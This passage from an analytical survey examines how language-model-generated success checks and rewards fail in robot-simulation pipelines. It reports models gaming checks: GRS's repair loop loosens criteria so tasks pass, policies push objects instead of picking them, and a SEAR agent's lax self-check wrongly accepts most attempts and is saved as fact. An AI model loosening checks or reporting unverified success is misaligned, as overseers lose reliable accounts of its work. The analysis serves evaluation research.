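It's good practice to separate the rate of tasks that run without errors from the rate of tasks with a working solution, since a third of the long tasks that ran without errors had no working solution. In the bottom-up tasks, most failures came from chaining the parts together. Hua and colleagues attribute RoboGen's lower numbers to its dependence on generated rewards and reinforcement learning, which they consider more fragile than a planner.

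But neither rate measures whether tasks were solved as described. If a task's own criteria decide what counts as solved, laxer criteria raise the solution rate, so the comparison between the two systems also depends on how strict each system's criteria are.

GenSim2 can reject a failed solution and ask the model for another, and the solution rate rises with the number of attempts. Hua and colleagues also tried having GPT-4V judge from a picture whether the planned motion would work. This could have served as a check from outside the code, but GPT-4V sometimes gave irrelevant answers about three-dimensional robot scenes.

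### GRS and the easiest fix

*GRS* (Zook, Sun and colleagues, 2024) adds generated tests to GenSim's format. The system starts from a single color image with depth data, identifies the objects on a table, and has a model propose a task and write the code. A language model writes a set of unit tests for that code. When a test fails, the system uses another prompt, called the router, to choose whether to revise the task code or the tests. The cycle repeats until the errors are gone or the system runs out of attempts.

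The prompt for the tests tells the model to test only the behavior of the robot policy, which is GenSim's scripted expert, and not the "goal structures". The tests therefore do not provide a separate check on the goals.

Zook and colleagues publish the tests for a task in which the robot packs food items into an open box. One requires the expert to finish with a total reward of 1. Another requires it to attempt at least one pick and one place. The last runs the expert again and compares the task's completion message with the string "task completed." A task can pass all of these tests as long as the expert can reach its goal, even if that goal doesn't match the task's description. None of the tests runs a policy that should fail, as later work does to test success checks.

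The router is prompted for "the easiest fix to make to reduce the number of failing tests", which is often to make the task easier. When the expert got only part of the reward, the model typically removed objects, allowed more steps or enlarged the target areas. The loop revises the code and the tests but not the task description. Allowing more steps does no harm, but a larger target area can let runs pass that don't fulfil the description, and removing objects can leave the code without some that the description names. In rare cases, the model rewrote the reward function or the expert from scratch. It sometimes replaced parts of the simulation with stand-ins. Rewriting the reward function removes the main advantage of a fixed format, which is that people wrote the scoring.

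Zook and colleagues ran GPT-4o 30 times on each of 10 scenes, with up to 10 fixes per run, and measured the average reward that the expert obtained:

| | Average reward |
|---|---|
| No image, no fixes | 0.47 |
| Image, no fixes | 0.49 |
| Fixes to the task code only | 0.65 |
| Fixes to code or tests, chosen by the router | 0.71 |

They present the router as a way to align the simulation with the task description. The reward can't show whether it does, because the reward comes from the goals in the revised code. The averages also leave out simulations with runtime errors, so they don't measure how many crashes the fixes removed. Some of the rise from 0.49 to 0.71 may come from real repairs, such as correcting a target that the expert couldn't reach, and some may come from goals that became easier, but the averages don't show how much came from each.

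In the final code for the food task, the line that sets the metric to "pose" has the comment "Changed to 'pose' for simpler task completion". The only other metric in GenSim's format is "zone", so the earlier version presumably used "zone". With the box as the zone, nearly all of an item would have to lie within the box's outline, which is 30 by 20 cm. With "pose", assuming that GRS kept GenSim's scoring function, only the item's center matters, and it has to be within 1 cm of the center of the box. A carton balanced across the rim would pass. An item that lands in the middle and is then pushed out by the next one would also pass, because the points already awarded for it are kept.

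The change also makes the check stricter in one respect, since a jar standing in a corner of the box now fails. The expert aims every item at the center, so the new metric rewards what the expert was already doing. The printed code leaves the list of zones empty, so every item scores zero under the "zone" metric. Filling in the box's position and size would have kept the original meaning, but changing one word was easier.

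## Generated rewards used as the measure of success

In GenSim and GenSim2, people wrote the scoring code and the language model picks what to score. Other systems have the model write a reward function, then use that reward, or the measurement it is based on, to decide whether the robot succeeded.

Suppose a language model writes only a reward for the tray task, equal to minus the horizontal distance in meters between the red box and the tray. If a run counts as a success whenever its reward rises above −0.10, this is the same success check as in the tray example, with the same gaps. A system can instead use no threshold and keep whichever run or policy collected the most reward, but then it picks a winner from every batch, even when every run failed.

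Most rewards add up several terms, so a good value for one can make up for a bad value for another. Suppose the reward also subtracts the distance the blue box has moved. A run that leaves the red box 2 cm from the tray's center and the blue box 7 cm from its starting place gets −0.09 and passes. A success check that requires every condition to hold would reject it.

If the success check is separate from the reward, a policy that collects a lot of reward but fails the check reveals a problem with one of them, and an engineer can find out which. That warning is lost when the reward is also the check. Training also pushes a policy to collect reward in any way it can, which in AnyTask's reward search meant pushing an object instead of picking it up. When the same reward measures success, the policy will tend to learn behavior that the check wrongly accepts whenever that behavior is easier than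 the real task.

### A trash can lid in RoboGen

In *RoboGen* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2024), which is by a different group from GenSim's, GPT-4 proposes a household task, builds the scene and splits the task into sub-steps. For each sub-step, GPT-4 writes a success check and either calls a ready-made motion, such as grasping, or writes a reward for reinforcement learning.

One of the published tasks is to throw trash away. GPT-4 splits it into seven sub-steps, from grasping the lid of the trash can to closing it again. This is its code for opening the lid, slightly shortened:

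```python
def _compute_reward(self):
    gripper = get_eef_pos(self)[0]
    lid = get_link_state(self, "TrashCan", "link_0")
    near = -np.linalg.norm(gripper - lid)

    angle = get_joint_state(self, "TrashCan", "joint_0")
    low, high = get_joint_limit(self, "TrashCan", "joint_0")
    diff = np.abs(angle - high)

    reward = near + 5 * (-diff)
    success = diff < 0.1 * (high - low)
    return reward, success
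```

Here `joint_0` is the hinge, and `diff` is how far the lid is from the upper end of the hinge's range. The reward rises as the lid opens and as the gripper gets closer to it. The sub-step succeeds when `diff` is less than 10 percent of the range. For a hinge with a 90-degree range, the lid has to open past 81 degrees.

The 10 percent comes from the prompt, where an example about a refrigerator door has the same success line. It is strict for a trash can, because people can drop trash in when the lid is at 70 degrees. The check would therefore reject runs that most readers would accept. It can also accept wrong runs, because the hinge angle only describes the lid relative to the can. If the simulated can is free to tip over, a can lying on the floor with its lid hanging open passes.

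The sub-step of putting the trash in the can passes when the trash's center is inside the bounding box of the can's body. The robot then releases the trash, grasps the lid and closes it, and none of the checks for these three sub-steps uses the trash's position. If the trash falls out after the robot lets go, all seven sub-steps can still pass.

RoboGen doesn't use the success line to pick which run to build on. It runs the learning algorithm eight times for each sub-step and starts the next sub-step from the final state with the highest reward. Although the reward and the success line share `diff`, they can rank runs differently, because the reward also includes the gripper's distance. Imagine the same code for a drawer that slides 40 cm, so that success requires the drawer to be within 4 cm of fully open:

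| | Drawer short of fully open | Gripper to drawer | Reward | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0 cm | 50 cm | −0.5 | yes |
| Run B | 6 cm | 10 cm | −0.4 | no |

The next sub-step would start from run B.

### Nineteen failures in 155 tasks

Wang, Xian and colleagues inspected 155 generated manipulation tasks by hand and found 19 failures. Thirteen came from the scene. In nine of those, the object couldn't do what the task required, such as a suitcase that doesn't open. Two stapler tasks needed objects that fit together precisely, and in the other two GPT-4 misread a joint. The remaining six failures came from the reward:

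- Fold Chair rewarded the robot for unfolding the chair.
- Unfold Chair rewarded it for folding the chair.
- Wash Hands had a wrong reward for one sub-step, moving the hands back and forth.
- Knock On Door had a reward that didn't really describe knocking.
- Correct Clock Time used a variable for the "standard time" that the code never defined.
- Deliver an Object had an error in the reward for taking an object through a door. The failure table gives no further detail.

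The clock task is the least worrying because its code has an undefined variable, so it crashes before it can accept any behavior. The system can then send the error back to the model. Washing and knocking are repeated motions, which a check on the final state can't verify.

Folding chairs are the worst case, because a joint angle doesn't indicate which end of its range is "folded". RoboGen's prompt tells GPT-4 to assume that the lower limit is the object's natural state, as with a closed box, but a folding chair has no obvious natural state. If the success line for Fold Chair uses the same `diff` as the reward, as it does for the trash can lid, it accepts an unfolded chair and rejects a folded one. S and D then have no runs in common, so every accepted run is a false acceptance. The training statistics wouldn't show the error, because the reward and the success rate would both rise as the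 robot got better at unfolding the chair.

The same confusion caused the two scene failures with misread joints. In Open Eyeglasses, a joint angle of zero meant the glasses were already unfolded. In Open Window Halfway, setting both joints to zero left the window open from the start. A check on the window's final joint value wouldn't reveal this, because a robot that closes an open window halfway also leaves it half open. Wang, Xian and colleagues suggest having a vision-language model check what each joint value means, which could fix all four tasks.

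Six of 155 tasks, about 4 percent, had rewards that looked wrong to a person who inspected them. The share of accepted runs that are wrong could be very different. A person who reads the lid code will probably find it reasonable. They would have to imagine or watch a policy that tips the can over to notice that the code accepts a can on its side.

The available functions make some omissions almost certain. For tasks with jointed objects, the prompt lists functions that return positions, orientations, joint values, bounding boxes and what the gripper is holding, but none that return a speed or a force. Yet one generated task is to spin a globe "gently", and another is to open a toilet lid "carefully". To detect that the robot flung the lid open, the code would have to store earlier positions and calculate the speed from them, which none of the prompt's examples do. Neither task is among the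 19 failures.

Wang, Xian and colleagues also had a human evaluator watch videos of the learned policies for 69 tasks, including some with soft objects and legged robots, and judge whether each training run had produced the skill. The average success rate was 77.4 percent. This is a better measure than the generated success lines, but it covers only tasks whose rewards and sub-steps were supposed to be correct, so it can't show the effect of a wrong reward. Oddly, Unfold Chair and Open Window Halfway appear both in this set, with success rates of 50 and 100 percent, and in the list of faulty tasks. Perhaps someone corrected them before training, but the paper doesn't explain the overlap.

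The paper reports no comparison between the human evaluator's verdicts and the results of the success checks in the code. Counting the runs that the code accepted but the evaluator rejected would have directly estimated how often the code accepted wrong behavior. Wang, Xian and colleagues acknowledge that verifying learned skills at scale remains a challenge.

### Eureka's fixed measure

RoboGen's results raise the question of whether a language model can write good rewards at all. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, provide the best-known evidence that it can. Their system searches for a reward like this:

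1. GPT-4 reads the task description and the simulator code, with any existing reward removed, and writes 16 candidate rewards.
2. The system trains a policy with each candidate that runs.
3. It scores each policy with a task metric, F, which is separate from all the candidates.
4. The best reward goes back to GPT-4 with a summary of its training, including how each term of the reward and F changed over time. GPT-4 then writes 16 new candidates.

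Each search has five rounds, for a total of 80 candidates, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task. The summary matters because F measures only how well a policy did, while the separate terms can show, for example, that a penalty never changed and needs a different scale.

On 20 tasks with a pair of robot hands, F is a yes-or-no test of success. On the other nine, which range from balancing a pole to controlling a four-legged robot, its form depends on the task. F comes with the benchmarks, so people wrote it, and Eureka belongs to the third arrangement described at the start. Its results are evidence about generated rewards, but they don't show whether GPT-4 could have written F.

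Eureka's reported 83 percent win rate over human rewards seems to count ties as wins. Ma and colleagues report that Eureka matched or exceeded the human reward on all nine tasks in the second group and on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, or 24 of 29 (83 percent).

A fixed measure keeps the comparison fair, but a search that optimizes for it can find its flaws. Suppose F has a flaw, and each candidate reward has a 1 percent chance of training a policy that exploits it. Among 80 candidates, the chance that at least one does so is 55 percent (1 − 0.99⁸⁰). If the exploit scores higher than proper behavior, the loop selects that reward and prompts GPT-4 for variations on it. The final evaluation also uses F, so the exploit would count as an improvement.

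### High scores for strange walking

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tests whether high scores from this kind of search reflect the behavior people wanted. Its benchmark, BIRD, runs Eureka and similar methods, gives them nearly equal training budgets, and uses Claude Opus 5 to write the rewards for all of them. Two of the paper's authors watched 257 clips of the trained policies without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated how fully the robot completed the task and, for most clips, how natural its behavior looked.

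HumanoidBench, where a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl, also uses a reward as its measure of success, though people wrote the reward. For walking, it multiplies terms for an upright posture, a speed close to 1 meter per second and low effort. A run succeeds if its rewards add up to 700 over 1,000 steps. Nine of the 67 policies in the study scored above 75 percent on this reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The published examples show robots flailing as they move forward.

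This result is weaker evidence against high scores in particular than it seems, because the low-scoring policies also looked unnatural. On HumanoidBench, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible. A high score for unnatural behavior also isn't necessarily a false acceptance, since a description that asks a robot to walk may not specify a gait.

Two hand-scripted policies are stronger evidence, because they earn about as much reward as the trained policies even though one hops along facing backward and the other rocks in place. Multiplying the reward terms prevents good posture from making up for a lack of speed, but it doesn't help when a term is missing, such as one for the direction the robot faces. BIRD's main comparison also uses a separate measure, the average forward speed over the run. A robot rocking in place would score close to zero, but one hopping along the track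 facing backward could still score well.

This table uses the completion ratings to compare benchmarks. The correlation is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the raters and the benchmark put the clips in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The averages are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Clips | Correlation | Average benchmark score | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
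| Meta-World (arm tasks) | 79 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Gym MuJoCo (simple moving bodies) | 41 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax (care for a patient) | 70 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench (walking, crawling) | 67 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

Meta-World's score is a separate success check that people wrote, while HumanoidBench's is a reward. This may explain why agreement is better on Meta-World, but the difference in tasks may also explain it. People can easily see whether a drawer is open, but they find it hard to judge the speed of a robot with a bad gait. The estimates are also rough, with 95 percent intervals of 0.04 to 0.47 for HumanoidBench and 0 to 0.76 for Assistax.

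The averages show that the two weak correlations have different causes. On HumanoidBench, the reward gave higher scores than the raters, who often didn't regard the behavior as walking or crawling. On Assistax, the raters gave higher scores than the benchmark, because from the camera's distance they often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching the patient. In those cases the code, which measures contact directly, was probably right.

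A reward that measures contact can still accept wrong behavior if its code doesn't limit the force. In one Assistax task, a robot has to scratch a patient's itch. A policy that scored above 75 percent on the benchmark's reward pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. The same policy did poorly on another Assistax reward, which is based on human preferences.

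The study had only two raters, both of them authors, so it can't show how natural most people would find these policies. Two raters are enough, though, to recognize that a robot hopping backward isn't walking normally. On the clips that both rated, their completion ratings correlated at 0.83 and their naturalness ratings at 0.54.

### If the model also writes the measure

If Eureka had no fitness function F and scored each policy with the reward that trained it, the scores of different candidates would not be comparable. Multiplying a reward by ten, for example, would raise a positive score tenfold without changing the behavior being rewarded.

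This problem doesn't arise within a single training run, because the reward stays the same, so a generated reward can be a useful measure there. One option tested in BIRD keeps the version of a policy that collected the most of its own reward during training, instead of the last version. This was one of only four design choices, out of 30, that clearly improved results.

A reward can train a policy well without resembling the measure of success. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares generated rewards with hand-written ones using EPIC distance, which measures how much two rewards differ in what they encourage. The distance is 0 when both favor the same policies. On Meta-World, random rewards averaged 0.65 and Eureka's rewards were at about 0.2. Eureka's distance did not shrink over five rounds of search, and it had almost no correlation with how well the trained policies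 scored. The search found rewards that were easier to learn from, but no closer to how the benchmark's designers had described the task.

The model could instead write F once, before the search, and keep it fixed. Comparisons between candidate rewards would then be fair again, but any mistake in F would affect all of them. If F counted unfolding a chair as success when the task was to fold it, the search would favor rewards for unfolding and reject rewards for folding. A human expert's reward for folding would also score lower than a generated reward for unfolding, so the model would appear to have outperformed the expert. If the model could revise F during the search, it might loosen F to raise the scores, much as GRS enlarged target areas so that failing tasks would pass.

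None of the 14 methods in BIRD selects rewards with a success check that a language model wrote. R\* comes closest. Its language model writes small programs that compare stretches of behavior, and the system adjusts the numbers in each reward to fit those comparisons, but R\* still selects the best reward by the benchmark's score.

BIRD includes an experiment in which a model's judgment replaces the human measure during the search. Two of its methods differ only in how they rank candidates. ERA-S uses the benchmark's own reward or success check, and ERA-U uses Claude Opus 5's ratings of frames from each run. They came first and second among the eight methods compared, so a search can do well without a hand-written measure to select by, though that ranking still relied on measures written by people. On high-scoring clips, ERA-U's judge differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average,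 nearly double its error on weaker clips, while the human raters' error stayed near 0.23 throughout. As a search improves, more of its candidates fall in the range where this judge is least accurate.

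## Generated checks that select training data

A reward search uses the success check's verdicts to choose between policies, while other systems use them to choose between individual runs. In these systems, a planner or scripted expert attempts a task many times, and the success check labels each attempt. The system saves the accepted runs as demonstrations, and either discards the rejected ones or tries again. A new policy then learns to imitate the saved runs by predicting what the robot did next at each moment. The training treats every saved run as a good example, so the policy also imitates the ones that the check accepted by mistake.

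The damage from wrong verdicts here depends on how many of the saved runs are wrong, since each wrong verdict adds one bad run to several hundred others. In OMNI-EPIC's archive, by contrast, a single wrong verdict misfiles a whole policy.

### How many saved runs are wrong

Let p be the share of runs that fulfil the task description, q the share of those runs that the check accepts, and f the share of the remaining runs that it accepts by mistake. Among the saved runs, the share of wrong ones is:

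f(1 − p) / (f(1 − p) + qp)

Take a check that accepts 95 percent of true successes and 10 percent of failures. For every 10,000 attempts, the system saves:

| Attempts that fulfil the description | Right runs saved | Wrong runs saved | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 500 | 10% |
| 30% | 2,850 | 700 | 20% |
| 5% | 475 | 950 | 67% |
| 1% | 95 | 990 | 91% |

On a task where the robot succeeds 5 percent of the time, accepting every successful run would lower the share of failures among accepted runs only from 67 to 66 percent. Halving the number of failures accepted would instead lower it to 50 percent. To lower it to 5 percent, the check would have to accept no more than about one in 380 failed runs.

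Retrying until the check passes doesn't change these shares if the attempts are independent. On each attempt, the system has a chance qp of saving a right run and a chance f(1 − p) of saving a wrong one. If the check rejects the run, the next attempt has the same chances. In the 5 percent case, the system needs about seven attempts to get an accepted run, and that run is wrong two times out of three.

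Retries change the share of wrong runs when a dataset covers several tasks. Suppose one task has a 30 percent success rate and another has 5 percent. If the system makes the same number of attempts at both, 33 percent of saved runs are wrong. If it keeps trying until it has saved 500 runs for each, the harder task contributes as many runs as the easier one, and the wrong share rises to 43 percent. Fixed quotas per task are common because they give a balanced dataset.

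As with GenSim's single-task training, the same check can't reveal the problem afterwards. A policy that reproduced the saved runs exactly would pass every time, even if two-thirds of its runs were wrong, and a second round of filtering would remove nothing. Real policies copy less exactly, but their remaining failures will tend to be ones the check accepts.

### Retrying until the check passes

*Scaling Up and Distilling Down* (Ha, Florence and Song, 2023) describes an early system of this kind. GPT-3 splits a task, such as putting a package in a mailbox, into subtasks and picks the object to act on in each. Sampling programs then choose a random grasp, a place to put the object and a path for the arm. GPT-3 also writes a success check for the task and for each subtask. Each check receives the simulator state from before and after the attempt.

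These checks fall between OMNI-EPIC's free code and GenSim's goal format. GPT-3 writes ordinary Python, but the prompt supplies human-written functions that test whether two things touch, whether a joint is near either end of its range, and whether one object is on top of another or inside it. An object counts as "inside" if at least 75 percent of its bounding box lies within the container's. That works for a mailbox, but the 4 cm red box from the tray example would never count as inside a tray with 1 cm walls.

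One of the generated checks that Ha and colleagues print is for moving a yellow block onto a catapult's arm. It only tests whether the block is on top of the arm, so it would accept a block the gripper was still holding there. This probably does little harm, because the check runs after the placing motion, when the gripper has normally let go.

If the check fails, the robot makes new random choices and tries again from wherever the last attempt left the objects. It goes on to the next subtask only when the check passes. These retries aren't independent, because a failed attempt might knock the package closer to the robot or out of reach, so the wrong share can rise or fall. A false rejection makes the robot redo a subtask it has already finished. A false acceptance moves it on too early, although the check for the whole task may still catch the mistake.

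The saved runs therefore contain failed attempts followed by recoveries, which proved useful for training. The table gives success rates in percent for the system that collected the data and for two policies trained by imitation, one on runs with retries and the other on runs without.

| | Data collector | Trained with retries | Trained without retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a toy bus on a block | 45.0 | 79.0 | 67.5 |
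| Launch a block with a catapult | 7.3 | 58.3 | 38.5 |
| Move a toy between bins | 82.0 | 80.0 | 32.5 |
| Send a package by mailbox | 3.0 | 62.0 | 0.0 |
| Put an object in a drawer | 31.8 | 55.8 | 22.7 |
| Average | 33.8 | 67.0 | 32.2 |

Ha and colleagues measured these rates with hand-written checks, so a policy couldn't score well just by learning the generated checks' mistakes.

The mailbox row is the most informative about label errors, because the collector succeeded in only 3 percent of runs. At the 10 percent false acceptance rate used in the calculation above, about 77 percent of the saved mailbox runs would have been wrong, and a policy trained on them would be unlikely to reach the 62 percent success rate that the trained policy did. If a policy succeeds no more often than the runs it was trained on, then at most 38 percent of the saved runs were wrong, and the check accepted fewer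 than 2 percent of failures. That assumption could be false, because a policy that has learned to keep trying might succeed more often than those runs. But the low false acceptance rate fits a direct test by Ha and colleagues, who reported verification accuracy of 100 percent for all four mailbox subtasks.

Across all domains, GPT-3's success conditions were 91.1 percent accurate, compared with 48.3 and 10.0 percent for two versions of Llama 2, an open model. Ha and colleagues ran GPT-3 with its randomness setting at zero, so it should write nearly the same check whenever it gets the same prompt. Its errors would then be concentrated in a few tasks, where a wrong check could mislabel a large part of the data, rather than making 9 percent of the labels wrong in every dataset.

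The accuracy figure also combines false acceptances with false rejections, which affect data collection differently. Ha and colleagues collected at least 500 accepted runs per task, and the mailbox task took two days on 256 processor cores. A check that rejects good runs makes collection slower, and somebody will probably investigate if a task produces no data. A check that accepts bad runs lets collection reach 500 sooner, so the error can be mistaken for an improvement.

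### A check that comes before the rest of the task

The success check has even more influence in *AnyTask* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), because a language model writes that check, `check_success`, first. The model is then given this code when it writes the scene reset, the robot's observations, the reward function and the scripted expert. The prompt for the expert includes an instruction to match the check. This makes the parts consistent, but a condition missing from the check can then be missing from the other parts too.

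AnyTask's prompt also requires the model to rephrase the task description so that it "exactly matches" the check, especially where the code contains numbers. In the prompt's example, "pick up an apple" becomes a task to lift the apple by half of the robot's reach, or 40 cm. This sensibly makes an arbitrary threshold visible, but in the notation used earlier, it changes D to fit S. If the check omits a condition and the new description drops it too, the two match but specify a task that nobody requested.

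Some of the printed task descriptions include conditions that a check could easily miss. In one task, the robot must lift a strawberry about 10 cm and hold it steady for a few seconds without disturbing a nearby plate. Gong and colleagues note that the check uses only the initial and final states. It could compare the plate's positions in those two states, but it couldn't determine how long the robot held the strawberry. They list this task among those on which trained policies succeeded.

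Gong and colleagues did test whether the code runs. They had each model generate 20 tasks with the same set of objects, then executed the reset, the observations and the check:

| | Code that runs | Errors in the success check |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 64% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76% | 8% |
| o3-mini | 84% | 0% |
| o3-mini, improved prompt | 96% | 0% |

The percentages fit 25 tasks better than 20, so the stated 20 may be a mistake. Like GenSim's runtime filter, this test doesn't show whether the verdicts are right.

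AnyTask also uses a vision judge, a vision-language model that decides from images whether the robot did the task. The system runs the scripted expert several times in parallel, and for each run the judge gives feedback, a verdict of success or failure, and its confidence. The model then revises the expert. These revisions raised the success rate in 86.4 percent of tasks. The system also compares the judge's verdicts with the check's "to monitor agreement", but Gong and colleagues publish no agreement figure.

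The useful number would be the share of accepted runs that the judge rejects, because overall agreement can be high even when most accepted runs are wrong. If the check from the calculation above were compared with a judge that is always right, and the robot succeeded 5 percent of the time, the two would agree on about 90 percent of runs, because most runs are failures that both reject. Yet two-thirds of the runs that the check accepted would be wrong.

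The RAI Institute, where Gong and colleagues developed AnyTask, describes a broader loop in its own account of the system. In that account, the vision judge also assesses whether the check correctly identifies success and failure, and a language model can change any of the generated code in response. These changes could repair a bad check, but they could also loosen a good one, as GRS's fixes sometimes did.

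### Pushing instead of picking

AnyTask produces some of its demonstrations with ViPR-Eureka, a modified version of Eureka's reward search. ViPR-Eureka begins training with the gripper already in a valid grasp and gradually withdraws this help. On pick-and-place tasks, it still learned to push objects instead of picking them up. Gong and colleagues describe this as reward hacking and cite it as one reason imitation learning had trouble with the data.

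The success check was probably at fault as well. AnyTask stores only successful runs, so any pushes in the saved data must have passed. This is the generated check for "pick up the marbles and place them next to the skillet lid", slightly shortened:

```python
def check_success(env):
    marbles = get_object_position(env, marbles_id)
    lid = get_object_position(env, skillet_lid_id)

    near = distance(marbles, lid) < 0.15
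    level = torch.abs(marbles[:, 2] - lid[:, 2]) < 0.1
    released = ~is_grasping_object(env, marbles_id, "")
    return near & level & released
```

This check is better than the first one for the tray because it includes height and release, but it accepts marbles that the robot pushed along the table. The rephrased description still begins with "pick up", so these runs are false acceptances even by AnyTask's wording. To reject them, the code would need a latch that records whether the gripper ever lifted the marbles off the table.

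A printed reward for another task, stacking a softball on a clamp, contains a different mistake. The check requires the ball to be less than 5 cm from the clamp horizontally. One term of the reward function uses that limit as the target, so it is highest when the ball is exactly 5 cm off center. The function also adds 10,000 points when the ball is close enough and high enough, and another 100 while the gripper is holding it, so holding the ball over the clamp earns more than letting go.

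Gong and colleagues set a low threshold for a solved task, which makes false acceptances more worrying. In their comparison with the original Eureka, they ran three rounds of reward search three times per task and counted the task as solved if any of the nine results had a success rate above 10 percent. If the generated check measured that rate and accepted 10 percent of failures, a policy that always failed would score about 10 percent. It would exceed the threshold roughly half the time, and at least one of nine independent results would almost always exceed it. The real false acceptance rate may be much lower, but nobody has published it. ViPR-Eureka solved 87 percent of the pick-and-place tasks in this comparison, but some of those policies may have pushed the object instead of picking it up.

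Wrong labels don't explain all the problems with this data. On lifting tasks, where pushing shouldn't pass as success, policies trained on ViPR-Eureka's runs averaged 4.7 percent in simulation, compared with 42.0 percent for those trained on the scripted expert's runs. Behavior learned through reinforcement learning may be harder to imitate.

The best evidence that AnyTask's labels can be good enough for training comes from tests on a physical robot. Gong and colleagues collected 1,000 demonstrations for each of eight tasks with the scripted expert, trained one policy per task, and ran each policy 30 times on real objects. The average success rate was 44 percent. Policies trained mostly on wrongly accepted demonstrations would be unlikely to do that well, though the result doesn't show how many of the demonstrations were wrong.

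The RAI Institute has since moved away from generated rewards. It reports that policies trained on them often exploit flaws in the reward or the simulator, and it considers success checks "significantly more reliable", though it gives no error rates for either. Its newer system, ExpertGen, first trains a policy to imitate the scripted expert, then applies reinforcement learning with the success check as the only training signal. This second stage adjusts the random input from which the policy generates its motions, which keeps the motions similar to the expert's. If the expert always picks up the object, the policy is less likely to discover that pushing it also passes the check. However, the check is now more exposed to exploitation, because training searches directly for behavior that it accepts.

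### A check calibrated on three failures

*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from a different team than GenSim's or RoboGen's, provides the clearest published case of a generated check going wrong. In SEAR, language-model agents write control code for robots, try it out, and save useful code and notes for later tasks. Some runs include a self-exploration phase in which the agent receives no instructions or outside verdicts, so it has to invent its own practice tasks and build its own way to detect success.

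In one of these, an agent based on Claude Opus 5 wrote a check for whether an object had reached its place. It calibrated the check on 16 episodes, including three failures in which nothing had moved. A check that only tested for movement would have classified all 16 correctly, but it would also have accepted an object that the gripper knocked over or dropped halfway.

The agent's check later marked 699 attempts as successful, and 91 percent of those verdicts were wrong. The agent also used the verdict to decide when to stop, so 637 attempts ended without another try at grasping the object. It then saved the verdict in its notes as a fact, which carried over to every later session.

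Three failures would be too few to test the check even if they were typical. A check that wrongly accepts 63 percent of failures has about a 5 percent chance of rejecting three in a row (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). These three also weren't typical, because the object didn't move in any of them.

The 91 percent is a share of the accepted attempts, so it doesn't show how lenient the check was. In the table at the start of this section, a check that accepts 10 percent of failures produces the same share when the robot succeeds 1 percent of the time. If the robot succeeded 5 percent of the time and the check accepted all of those successes, it must have accepted about 54 percent of the failures. Wang and colleagues don't report the numbers needed to tell these cases apart.

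The affected run scored 4.6 percent. Two other runs with the same setup but without this check scored 15.5 and 23.6 percent. The check very likely contributed to the gap because it stopped so many attempts early, but some of the gap may be luck, since Wang and colleagues found that two runs with identical setups can differ by 20 points.

These verdicts affected the agent's code and notes, but no neural network learned from them. The case is therefore evidence of how such a check can fail and how the error spreads, but it doesn't measure how wrong labels affect imitation learning. In Ha and colleagues' system, a check like this would have ended the retries early and saved the failed runs as demonstrations.

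SEAR also has a mode in which agents train a neural network on runs that they collect, and its results show why a very strict check can do harm too. On the benchmark's hardest group of tasks, the trained policies succeeded 20.8 percent of the time when they had fewer than 50 successful demonstrations of a task, and 94.0 percent when they had 300 or more. This gap overstates the effect of quantity, because harder tasks also yield fewer demonstrations. Still, a check that rejected most good runs along with the bad ones could leave a policy with too little to learn from.

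## Testing the check itself

SEAR's agent tried its success check on 16 episodes before relying on it, but the only failures among them were three in which nothing moved. A test can find an error only on the runs it includes. The easiest tests use runs whose verdict is obvious in advance. To find false acceptances, a person or program must build a run that the code would accept but a person would judge a failure.

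### Runs with an obvious verdict

Most generation systems at least execute the code, as GenSim's filters do. Another easy test is to reset the scene and keep the robot still until the time limit. The check should return false throughout. This catches tasks that are already complete at the start. RoboGen's window task, where the window started half open, would fail this test, and so would a drawer task whose check only requires the drawer to end where it began. If the starting positions are random, the test needs repeated resets. When 2 percent of starting layouts pass the check, ten resets have an 18 percent chance of exposing the problem and a hundred have an 87 percent chance.

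The opposite test puts the scene directly into its finished state, where the check should return true. *RoboPlayground* (Wang, Ung and colleagues, 2026) uses this test for block-building tasks that users describe in plain English and a language model turns into code. Before running any physics, the system builds a graph of which block should rest on which. It rejects a goal in which A supports B, B supports C and C supports A, or in which some block has no chain of supports leading down to the table. The simulator then starts with the blocks in their final places and runs for 50 steps without robot action to let them settle. The check must return true at that point and stay true for another 50 steps. If a block drifts more than 1 cm in that time, or moves more than 2 cm vertically, the task fails.

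This catches goals that can't exist, goals that collapse, and checks that reject their own goal, but showing that a robot could reach the goal requires solving the task. *FATE* (2026) works on long tasks for a simulated arm on a mobile base, using a motion planner for the driving and a policy trained by reinforcement learning for the parts that involve contact. According to a survey, *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), *FATE* separates static checks (of meaning, geometry and preconditions) from checks during execution, and repairs whichever part fails.

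A solved task shows that the check accepts at least one run that the robot can produce. A failed attempt shows much less, because the solver may be at fault. In *Agentic Scaling of Embodied Tasks in Simulation for Synthetic Data Collection* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an agent based on GPT-6 Astra attempted tasks that a second agent had built from existing kitchen tasks, and completed about 38 percent of them. The failures came from poor choices of action, robots that didn't suit the task and problems in the software that connected the parts, so they are weak evidence about the checks.

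The first check for the tray task, which only compares the red box's horizontal distance from the tray with 10 cm, passes all of these tests. The code runs. The check returns false when an idle robot leaves the box at the foot of the ramp. It returns true when the box is placed in the tray, where it stays put, and when a robot does the job properly. Yet it also returns true when the box is on the floor under the platform. In the notation used earlier, the tests show that one run is outside S and two are inside it, but they don't include a search for runs in S \ D.

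The solver may produce such a run by accident. A policy trained with reinforcement learning is more likely than a scripted expert to pass the check in an unintended way, as AnyTask's pushing policies did. If nobody watches the video, the system will record the false acceptance as proof that the task is solvable.

### Misreadings that every test shares

Someone must specify the finished state for a finished-state test. If the model that wrote the check also specifies that state, the test compares the model's interpretation of the task with itself.

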